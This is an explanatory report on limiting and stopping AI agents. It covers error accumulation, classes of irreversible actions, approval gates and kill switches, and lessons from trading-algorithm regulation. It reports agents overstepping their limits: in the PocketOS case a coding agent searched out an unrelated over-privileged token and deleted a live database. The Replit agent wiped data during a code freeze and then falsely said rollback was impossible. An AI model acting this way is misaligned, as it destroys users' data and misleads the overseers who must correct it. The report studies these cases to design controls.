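# Governing goal-directed AI agents: limits on action, shutdown and the control of irreversible steps

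## From answers to actions: what an agent is and how it can be limited

An AI agent is a large language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) that other software runs in a loop. The model requests actions and the software carries them out, in pursuit of a goal that a person has set, such as fixing a software bug, booking a trip or paying a month's invoices. Chatbots run on the same models, but they answer a question and wait, whereas an agent can change a database, send an email or move money before anyone has read its output. Developers, companies and legislators are therefore looking for ways to limit what agents do, reverse their mistakes and stop them while they run.

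### The agent loop

A language model by itself produces only text. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out actions. It holds the tools, which are functions such as "read this file" or "make this payment", and the credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that let a program use an account or service.

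1. A person gives a goal, and the harness sends it to the model with a list of the available tools.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a request, which names a tool and supplies the values to use, for instance an amount and an account number.
3. The harness runs the tool, refuses to run it, or waits for a person's consent.
4. The harness adds the result to the record of the conversation and sends the whole record back to the model, which produces its next request or a final answer.

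A model's request becomes an action only when the harness executes it. Until then, a request to delete a database is only text, no more dangerous than a chatbot's sentence about deleting one. Controls in the harness, or in the systems it has credentials to access, therefore work regardless of what the model writes. However, some tools run outside the customer's harness. Anthropic runs web searches and some code on its own servers, and the customer's program usually sees those steps only after they finish, too late for its harness to block them.

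The loop can run many times before the user gets a reply. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may make hundreds of tool calls first, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026). Its main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine. The reply may be a single sentence reporting that the job is done, so reading it is a poor substitute for reviewing the work.

### One wrong account number

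Suppose a company has two suppliers with similar names, and a model reading old invoices mistakes one supplier's account number for the other's. If the model is a chatbot, it can only report the wrong number, and a clerk has to copy it into the bank's payment form. The clerk can first compare it with the latest invoice, but may not bother. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn that people who receive an AI system's advice may come to rubber-stamp it. Still, a person makes the final decision and has a chance to catch the error.

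An agent with a payment tool puts the same number into a request. The harness executes the request, and the bank returns a confirmation. The confirmation correctly shows that a payment went through, but not that it went to the wrong recipient. The agent marks the invoice as paid, saves the number in the supplier's record and reuses it for next month's payment. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls this pattern "history error accumulation", in which later steps reuse an early mistake, such as a wrong ID, as though it were correct, and the results can be consistent with one another but still wrong.

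Reed and colleagues separate goal autonomy, which stays with the user, from solution autonomy, which the agent has. In the example, the clerk chose the goal of paying the invoices, but the agent chose to take the number from an old invoice, and the clerk never saw this as a choice.

Something similar happened in February 2026 with Lobstar Wilde, an AI cryptocurrency-trading bot. Sikder (2026) reports in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* that the bot sent a stranger about 1,000 times as many tokens as intended, worth roughly $250,000 at the time. The news site ForkLog later put their value at $440,000. It also relays an onlooker's unconfirmed suggestion that the bot misread a raw figure from another program and sent 52.439 million tokens instead of 52,439. If so, a chatbot making the same mistake would only have displayed the wrong number.

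Agents' speed makes such slips harder to catch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked without interruption for a median of about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand stretches lasted more than 45 minutes. Even a short stretch is long enough for serious damage. In April 2026 an agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. An agent's mistakes can also spread further than a chatbot's, because they can reach every system its credentials open without a reader having to act on them first.

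### How errors accumulate

If an agent gets each step right with the same probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never repairs an error, then it gets *t* steps right in a row with probability *p*^*t*. At 99% reliability per step, the probability of getting 100 steps right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so nearly two runs in three contain at least one error.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the number of steps at which the chance of a faultless run falls to *s*. This is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the agent's reliability at each step. The chance falls to 50% after about 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in reliability per step allows a much longer task. But to have a 99% chance of completing 100 steps without error, an agent needs about 99.99% reliability at each step.

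Real agents break these assumptions in both directions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which words to look up, and had them keep a running total, a task that needed no planning. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best performer in the main test fell from near-perfect accuracy on the first step to below 50% within 15 turns. The more errors the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reasoned before answering largely escaped this effect. The models tested date from 2025, and current ones manage far longer tasks, but the experiment shows how one error can make the next more likely.

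Agents can sometimes correct their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes a web agent that selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field in a travel search, then recovers without help. Such recovery is far from reliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs in which an error led to a visible symptom. In 68 of them, or 72%, evidence against the error appeared before the symptom. Of those 68, the agents acted on the evidence in only 7, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. When they did make a new plan, it typically kept the false belief behind the error. The sample leaves out errors that agents fixed early, so it cannot give an overall rate of repair, but self-correction seems a weak safeguard against a wrong account number.

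Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that the risk stays roughly constant, which would give each agent a half-life, like a radioactive substance. He gave up that hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton pointed to a falling risk.

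*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths, the data behind both views, cannot decide between them. If each task has a constant failure rate, but some tasks have higher rates than others, the long tasks that agents still complete will mostly be those with low rates. The average risk will then seem to fall even though it stays constant within each task. In Zhao's experiments with two models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the first steps, which the short and long versions shared. The 37% is best treated as a baseline for thinking about long tasks, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

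### Degrees of autonomy and the move from reading to acting

How many steps pass between one human check and the next depends on the way people set the agent up. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user:

- **Operator:** the user directs every action.
- **Collaborator:** user and agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any point.
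- **Consultant:** the agent leads and turns to the user for expertise and preferences.
- **Approver:** the agent involves the user only when it fails or reaches a step that needs consent.
- **Observer:** the user can watch the logs and press an emergency off switch, and has no other part in the work.

The same model can be used at any of these levels, and an agent may be allowed to read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation.

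The best available measure of what agents can do at these levels comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 publicly available agent tools into tools for perception (reading data), reasoning, and action (changing something outside the agent). Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. These are harder to police than a tool with one function because the same mouse click can open a page or confirm a purchase. The number of servers offering payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

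Downloads are a proxy for agents' actions, since they count installations rather than executed actions. The download data cover only about a fifth of the servers in the collection and lean heavily towards software development, but the direction is still clear enough. In a survey that Stein cites, 68% of organisations deploying agents typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person stepped in. If each step has a 99% chance of success, independent of the others, all ten succeed about 90% of the time.

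### Irreversible actions and commit points

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them takes far more effort or expense than the action itself. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines irreversibility in nearly the same way. It distinguishes an agent's own record, which the harness can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which the harness can restore only in part. If an agent sends money to the wrong account, for example, deleting the account number from the conversation does not return the money.

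An agent's actions range from harmless to irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) divides this range into five classes, shown here with an example of each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Looking up a balance |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Editing a private file that has a backup |
| Compensable | A further action at a known, bounded cost | Making a booking with a fixed cancellation fee |
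| Hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process | Removing access that only an administrator can restore |
| Irreversible | No recovery or adequate compensation exists | Sending a confidential file to a stranger |

In this scheme, exact restoration requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent or its user already has the authority to restore it, and that no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. The wrong payment fails the last two conditions, however good the company's records are, because the money is now in a stranger's account.

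The boundaries are open to dispute. *Task-State Governance* (2026) holds that a cancellation message can remedy a mistaken notice. Waghmare and Sufi place any intended delivery of content to outsiders in the last class, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. The first view suits an e-mail that gives the wrong meeting time, and the second suits one that discloses a medical record, so the danger of a call to a tool can't be judged from a name like "send e-mail" alone. When Sufi reviewed the project's draft labels with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft labels and 67 were more severe.

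The commit point is the moment after which the agent's software can no longer take an action back. For an e-mail, this is when the software hands the message over for delivery. The commit point can come earlier than a developer expects. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a change to a database became permanent before the tool reported back, so a later rollback command could not undo it. A second update could restore the old value because the researchers had saved it beforehand. An action may therefore still be reversible after its commit point, but any repair is a new action, which can also fail.

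Few agent actions seem to be irreversible. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' traffic, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Claude classified the calls and could see little of the customers' wider systems.

### Four kinds of control

An **action limit** is a bound that software outside the model enforces on what an agent may do, how much, how fast or with which accounts. A list of approved payees would have stopped the wrong payment if the stranger's number was not on it. An instruction is weaker because the model may fail to follow it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of telling Claude to flag any expense above a hundred dollars. That instruction becomes an action limit only if the harness or the expense system rejects such a claim when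 the model fails to flag it. A limit may also cover only some of an agent's tools. In Codex, according to Bolin, the restrictions on files and network access apply to the command-line tool that Codex supplies, while tools from outside servers must enforce their own.

An **approval gate** is a point where the agent must wait for a person or a checking program to allow a step. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs to see where different rules would have asked for consent. A simple rule that separated reading from writing would have caused 1,895 pauses across 1,209 harmless runs. It would also have missed 11 of 29 actions linked to successful attacks, and all 11 depended on whether web retrieval was treated as a way for data to leak out. Every pause takes someone's time, which has to be weighed against the harm the pause might prevent. Frequent pauses also lead to approval fatigue,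 in which people get so many requests that they approve them without reading them.

**Reversibility** means arranging the work so that someone can undo a mistake. The harness can save the current state before each change. It can also use staging, which keeps the agent's changes separate from the real system until someone accepts them. For example, holding a batch of payments until evening gives the clerk an afternoon to notice a wrong number. Undoing a change can also destroy other work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole file after a colleague had edited it, the restoration erased the colleague's edits every time. Restoring a backup also can't reverse the disclosure of a confidential file to a stranger.

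A **stop mechanism** is any means of halting an agent that is already running, from cancelling its task to revoking its credentials. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a safe state, in which they do no further harm. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that the image of a button is misleading because an agent's work may be spread over several programs and companies, so a stop at one point may leave activity running at another. Cancelling the clerk's agent, for example, does not stop a payment that the bank has already accepted. For some systems, such as a car in moving traffic, standing still may be dangerous.

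## A database deleted in nine seconds: PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to use a stop mechanism. On Saturday, rental shops had no record of the customers who came to collect their cars. PocketOS got its data back on Sunday.

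Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026) on X the day after the deletion. He blames "systemic failures" at Cursor, which makes the coding agent, and Railway, the cloud provider that stored the database. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) retells the post with long quotations and some commentary. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane and Abdelwahab agree on what the agent did but differ on how Railway's tokens and backups work.

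The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026, though some reports have the wrong date. Crane's post begins with "Yesterday afternoon", and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) dates the post to Saturday, 25 April. *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (ChatAI, 2026) mistakenly puts the deletion on "Friday, April 25, 2026".

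### A routine task and a single request

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, which in this case ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of its system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the storage space that holds a database's files.

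According to gu-log, the agent lacked permission to delete volumes, so it searched for a token that had it and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom web domains. Crane did not know that the token also gave full access to Railway's programming interface (API), which lets programs send the commands a person would give in Railway's dashboard. The agent sent the API one request, containing the command "volumeDelete", the ID of a volume and the token. Railway's software immediately deleted the volume, which held the live database.

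The agent therefore acted on at least one mistaken inference, that deleting a volume would fix a credential mismatch. It may also have acted on a second, that the volume belonged only to the test environment, though the evidence for this is the agent's own explanation.

### What the "confession" is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it produced what he calls a confession. The agent wrote "I guessed instead of verifying" in a list of principles it had violated. It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them.

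The model generated this explanation as it generates any other reply, from the record of the conversation, which by then included the rules, the deletion and Crane's question. The explanation is not a log of the computation that led to the deletion, and it might have read much the same if the cause had been different. It shows only that the model could match the rules to the deletion afterwards, although gu-log treats it as proof that the agent understood its rules and chose to break them.

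Some of its content can be checked against other sources. Railway confirms the request, and Crane says the quoted rules are consistent with Cursor's published instructions to the model and PocketOS's project rules. The guess about the test environment is reasonable, since the agent was working there, but nothing outside the text supports it.

### Five conditions and five controls

A wrong inference about a volume does not have to destroy a company's database, and people make such mistakes too. On 7 May 2026, about two weeks after the PocketOS deletion, the Railway customer muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had accidentally replaced the volume of a live database. At PocketOS, five conditions turned the agent's mistake into a lost weekend. For each condition, a different control would have prevented that outcome.

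| Condition | Control that would have broken the chain | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had to approve the request | A person's consent before any destructive request to a live system | Approval gate |
| The agent could read a file that held a live token | Keeping such tokens where the agent cannot read them | Action limit |
| The token gave access to the whole Railway account | A token that can only manage domains | Action limit |
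| The API deleted the volume at once | A delay during which the customer can cancel | Reversibility |
| The backups disappeared along with the volume | A copy stored elsewhere, out of the token's reach | Reversibility |

Cursor's documentation describes guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying live systems. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), so it remained unclear why those guardrails did not stop this request. One reason may be that the agent used curl, a general-purpose program for sending requests over the internet. Curl can also fetch a harmless web page, so a gate that checks only the program's name must either interrupt the agent constantly, which leads to approval fatigue, or let the deletion through.

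Crane wants Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or answering a text message or an email. An agent can type the name, but the other two would have worked if the agent had no access to the phone or the mailbox.

#### Narrowly scoped credentials

A narrowly scoped credential follows the security principle of least privilege by working only for the data and operations that a task needs. If the agent's token had been limited to managing domains, the agent could have made the same wrong inference and sent the same request, but Railway would have refused it.

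Crane complains that Railway's customers cannot restrict a token by operation, environment or resource, but Abdelwahab replies that they can. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, for one workspace (a team's shared area) or for one project, and a project token can cover a single environment. PocketOS's token had the widest scope. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

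Crane seems to be wrong about environments. He may be right about operations, because Abdelwahab describes all three tokens by the part of Railway they give access to and mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that a user has authorised. If PocketOS's domains belonged to the live site, the token it created to manage them would have needed access to the live environment, which also held the database. A token limited to the test environment would have blocked the deletion, but PocketOS could not have used it to manage those domains.

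PocketOS was also partly responsible. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* traces the failure to the agent's access to live systems. Crane says in the company's defence that it would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. That is plausible, but keeping every live credential out of the agent's reach would have protected PocketOS even if it didn't know.

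Railway now steers agents towards a hosted service that leaves no token on disk. The user signs in through a browser and picks the projects that the agent may use. The service's fixed set of tools rules out improvised requests, but Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that it makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. The service also gives no protection if the agent finds an old token on the same machine and sends its request directly to the API, as happened here.

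#### Delay and backups

Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume in the dashboard 48 hours to change their mind. The API deleted volumes immediately because companies' automated scripts relied on that behavior. People normally use the dashboard, but agents often use the API, where the delay did not apply. Within days of the incident, Railway extended the delay to the API.

Crane wrote that Railway stores a volume's backups inside the volume itself, and Railway's documentation warned that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." A customer, tlonny, had already asked how to avoid this in a post on the company's forum, *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. But Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups. The deletion through the API had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard.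 At first, having a backup made little practical difference to Crane, because he could not reach it and did not know it existed.

### The recovery, and what "irreversible" means

PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental shops rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. On the Sunday, Leib reports, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had stepped in and got the data restored within 30 minutes. This is consistent with headlines about a 30-hour outage, because the 30 minutes started only once Cooper and Crane were in touch.

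Early reports treated the loss as permanent. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, still records "significant data loss". On Friday evening Crane would have had good reason to call the deletion irreversible. By Sunday it belonged in the class that Waghmare and Sufi call hard to recover, because only Railway's staff could repair it. Today, data deleted by the same request can be restored for 48 hours, so the commit point has moved from the moment of the request to the end of that period.

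Whether an action is irreversible therefore depends on the system that receives it and on what copies exist elsewhere. An agent, or a person asked to approve its request, may know neither. It seems sensible to treat a deletion as irreversible until someone has shown that they can restore the data, even though this will sometimes delay deletions that turn out to be harmless. Crane, unsure whether the data could be recovered, spent a day rebuilding records that Railway could have restored.

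Recovering the data did not undo all the harm either. The rental shops had gone through Saturday without bookings, and PocketOS had lost its weekend. Judged by what it took to repair the damage, the nine-second request still counts as irreversible, even though the data survived.

Railway's fix has limits. A volume deleted on a Friday afternoon is gone for good on Sunday afternoon, before anyone returns to an office that is closed for the weekend. Railway emails the customer a link for restoring the volume, but someone has to read it in time. The delay also seems to cover only deleting a volume, not wiping it, which empties the volume but keeps it. The forum reply to muckenhammer-create makes this distinction, and in August 2026 Railway's guide to database backups still warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The guide recommends logical dumps, exports of a database's contents that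 a customer can store elsewhere.

In September 2026, Railway added a command that lets customers and their agents restore a database to an earlier moment, such as 30 minutes ago (*Changelog #0306*, 2026). The command puts the restored version in a separate service and leaves the current database unchanged, so a mistaken restoration does not erase newer work.

### An earlier case: Replit, July 2025

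Nine months before the PocketOS deletion, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent of Replit, a platform for building software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change the live system. The agent also had instructions not to proceed without human approval. It too produced a confession, which described it as panicking.

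According to HackerNoon, the agent said that a rollback was impossible, but this turned out to be untrue. Anyone who had relied on the agent's account of its own mistake might have given up on recoverable data.

Reports of the incident blame a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested that explanation with a system called ROGUE-AI. It rebuilds a reported incident offline in two versions, which differ only in the hazard that the report blames. The effect of the hazard on a model *M* is the difference between two probabilities:

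τ(*M*) = Pr[harm | hazard present] − Pr[harm | hazard removed]

In the Replit version, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search function. Running the project's tests is a normal way to check such a fix, but here it recreates a table in the live database and wipes 1,206 records. In the control version, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions where the tests used the live database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Because the researchers set the hazard themselves, this difference of roughly 0.5 measures the hazard's effect rather than that of some other feature of the task.

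The experiment shows that a shared database is enough to cause this harm without an attacker or unusual instructions. The matching control is to give development work its own database and credentials. The researchers had no access to Replit's logs, so the experiment cannot show what happened inside Replit's system in 2025.

### How typical are these cases?

Wang and colleagues also collected incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They started with 253 and had AI agents check each against the most detailed source available. Of these, 76 needed a correction and 2 conflicted with their sources. According to one headline, for example, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

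After further exclusions, 199 incidents remained in which an action chosen by an agent had caused harm or served an attacker. Most were attacks demonstrated by researchers, findings from AI companies' own tests or reports of attack campaigns, but 72 had caused harm in real use, and 62 of those involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases, followed by data disclosure and containment breaches, with 10 each. The most common causes were a wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21), meaning that the agent took a high-impact action that would have required a confirmation, a limit or narrower access in a human process. The PocketOS deletion has features of both causes.

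Unlike the PocketOS deletion, 88 of those 89 incidents demonstrated by researchers involved an adversary, usually someone who planted instructions in text that the agent would read. Defences against planted instructions have nothing to detect when an agent picks the wrong volume by mistake.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, from 2022 to early September 2026, and a wider range of events. Of its 487 records, 92 describe failures without an adversary. Of those failures, 87 did real harm, compared with only 5 of the 285 vulnerabilities and research demonstrations. This difference partly reflects how events get into the registry, since an accident usually becomes news because it hurt someone, while researchers try to publish a vulnerability before it hurts anyone. The authors disclose a conflict of interest, as their employer sells security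 products for agents.

Less newsworthy failures are easier to find in developers' complaints. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 issues that users had filed on GitHub, where developers share code and report faults, and confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary use. The largest category was breaking an explicit constraint (221 issues), followed by destructive operations (134), though an issue could fall into more than one category. Data loss occurred in 170 issues, and the researchers rated 326 as high or critical in severity. More than 65% of the failures occurred during bug fixing and setup or configuration, and PocketOS's agent was trying to fix a configuration problem.

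These collections make it fairly clear that PocketOS was not an isolated incident. Agents working on ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved, have destroyed data many times, and such reports continue. In September 2026, for example, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. The developers of the undo system YoloFS drew on a further 290 reports of damage to files.

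#### Would current models repeat the mistakes?

Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of their incidents in 108 versions and ran five models on them. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on a subset where the other five caused it in 15% to 35%. Some mistakes seem to have disappeared. For example, only an older or weaker model repeated a mistaken cryptocurrency transfer worth $441,000.

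The experiments also compared ways of preventing the harm. Restating a rule left most of the harm, which fits the failure of the written rules at PocketOS and Replit. A warning that named the specific hazard and its consequence after each tool output worked much better, and cut harm to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%. But only someone who knows about a hazard can write such a warning, and Crane did not know what his token could do.

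When a user had to confirm actions, the five models caused no harm. The "user" in these tests was a program that approved only what the task had asked for, so the result is an upper bound on how much harm a busy person would prevent.

### Why nobody can give a rate per use

The three collections cannot show how often agents cause harm, because they give neither the total number of harmful runs nor the number of all runs. They count only the harmful runs that somebody noticed, made public and described well enough for the researchers to include, and they do not record runs in which nothing went wrong. Whether a hundred known accidents is alarming or reassuring depends on whether they happened in ten thousand runs or ten billion.

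Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The ROGUE-AI collection has 63 eligible incidents from all of 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, but people may also have used them more or reported their failures more often.

Percentages within a collection can mislead as well. In the Agent Incident Registry, among cases where a generative AI system acted, 54% of the records on fully autonomous agents involve real harm, against 8% for agents that need approval. This gap is weak evidence for approval gates because the approval group contains only two records of accidents or real-world attacks. The rest are vulnerabilities and demonstrations, which rarely involve real harm whatever the agent's autonomy. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the gap as an effect of autonomy. They also found that leaving out the ten largest sources of records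 raised the overall share with real harm from 24% to 40%, so this share depends heavily on who publishes.

Al Hasan and Biswas also state that their figures show where reported failures are concentrated, not how often a task fails. Yet they conclude that letting an agent change code makes a serious breakdown more likely. That is a reasonable belief, but the reported issues alone cannot establish it, because developers may ask agents to fix bugs far more often than to write documentation.

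The 18% to 33% in the replications is a true rate, but only for tasks that the researchers had built to contain a hazard. For everyday use one would also need to know how common such hazards are:

Pr[harm] ≈ Pr[hazard] × Pr[harm | hazard]

Suppose the second factor is 25%. If one task in 1,000 contained a hazard of this kind, one in 4,000 would end in harm. If only one in 100,000 did, the figure would be one in 400,000. None of the collections measures the first factor, how often tasks contain such a hazard. Companies that run the models are better placed to measure it because they can at least count what agents do. Anthropic's sample of its customers' tool calls provides a total number of actions, which the collections lack, but it does not record how many of those calls were mistakes.

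## Limits on trading algorithms: Knight Capital and the rules on market access

Banks and brokers were using software that acts faster than people can check it long before AI agents existed. Their trading algorithms decide when to buy or sell, at what price and in what quantity, with little or no human involvement. A fault in one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour. Regulators in the United States and Europe therefore require firms to put action limits on their algorithms, and European rules also require a stop mechanism. Failures at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 show how such controls perform when something goes wrong, and help in judging which controls could work for AI agents.

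### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because code it had stopped using nine years earlier started running again. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

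Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders even after the customer's order was filled if someone had switched it on.

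In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody noticed the mistake, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began sending staff e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

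When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the reused flag activated Power Peg on the eighth. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. After about 45 minutes, Knight held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and was short $3.15 billion in 74 others.

Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system went on trading. To fix it, they at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. They apparently, and reasonably, suspected the update, but the new code was what kept Power Peg from running on those servers. New orders then set off Power Peg there too. Staff could have disconnected SMARS from the market without diagnosing the fault, but Knight had given them no guidance on when to do so.

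Knight checked customers' orders before they reached SMARS, but it had no adequate check on the orders SMARS sent out. The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the account to any control that could block orders. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed that limit in under a second. Knight's main monitoring tool depended on a person watching it, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

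### The market access rule

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure, and most of it had applied to Knight for over a year. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that some brokers had let customers trade under the broker's identifier without passing the orders through the broker's own systems. The broker was legally responsible for these trades, but some brokers did not check the orders beforehand and might not even know about them. The rule ended this unchecked, or "naked", access. Customers can still send orders straight to an exchange if the orders first pass checks that the broker controls.

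The SEC illustrated the danger with an algorithm that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm takes two minutes to notice, the orders add up to:

1,000 orders × 120 seconds × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million

A monitoring team can reduce only the 120 seconds. A check before each order can cap the total however long people take to notice. Under the rule, a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that seem to be mistakes because of their price, their size or their repetition. A credit check of this kind could accept a new order only if

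*P* + *O* + *q* × *p* ≤ *L*

where *P* is the value of the positions already held, *O* the value of orders sent but not yet filled, *q* × *p* the number of shares in the new order times their price, and *L* the limit. Leaving out *O* is risky because a fast program can send many orders before the first trades come back. Knight's position limits for some of its trading groups had this gap.

The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for customers that are registered brokers. It can't rely on a customer's assurance that the customer's own software has limits. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

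The rule lets each firm choose its own numerical limits and judge whether its controls are adequate, which is flexible but leaves room for self-deception. Knight's staff concluded that the firm complied after an assessment in which they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, another part of Knight traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for the 2012 failure, in what it called its first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

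### Europe's kill function and trading halts

The European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) calls for controls before an order reaches an exchange, alerts during trading and further controls afterwards. Article 15, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, is more specific about pre-trade controls than the American rule. It requires price collars, which block or cancel orders outside a set price range, and maximum values and volumes for each order.

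Article 12, *Kill functionality*, also requires an investment firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange or other trading venue it uses. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer by the EU's securities markets authority, addresses whether a bank with several trading systems needs a single kill switch for all of them. It stresses that the bank must be able to cancel any or all of its outstanding orders at once.

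The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Otherwise it may have to cancel either all its orders or none while it investigates. At Knight, the account that collected the unwanted positions also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from.

A kill function can cancel an order only before its commit point, which is execution. At Knight, it would have left the firm holding the shares that SMARS had already bought, and new orders would have replaced the cancelled ones unless someone also stopped SMARS. Stopping an algorithm does not always lead to a safe state, because its owner may still hold positions that lose value by the minute.

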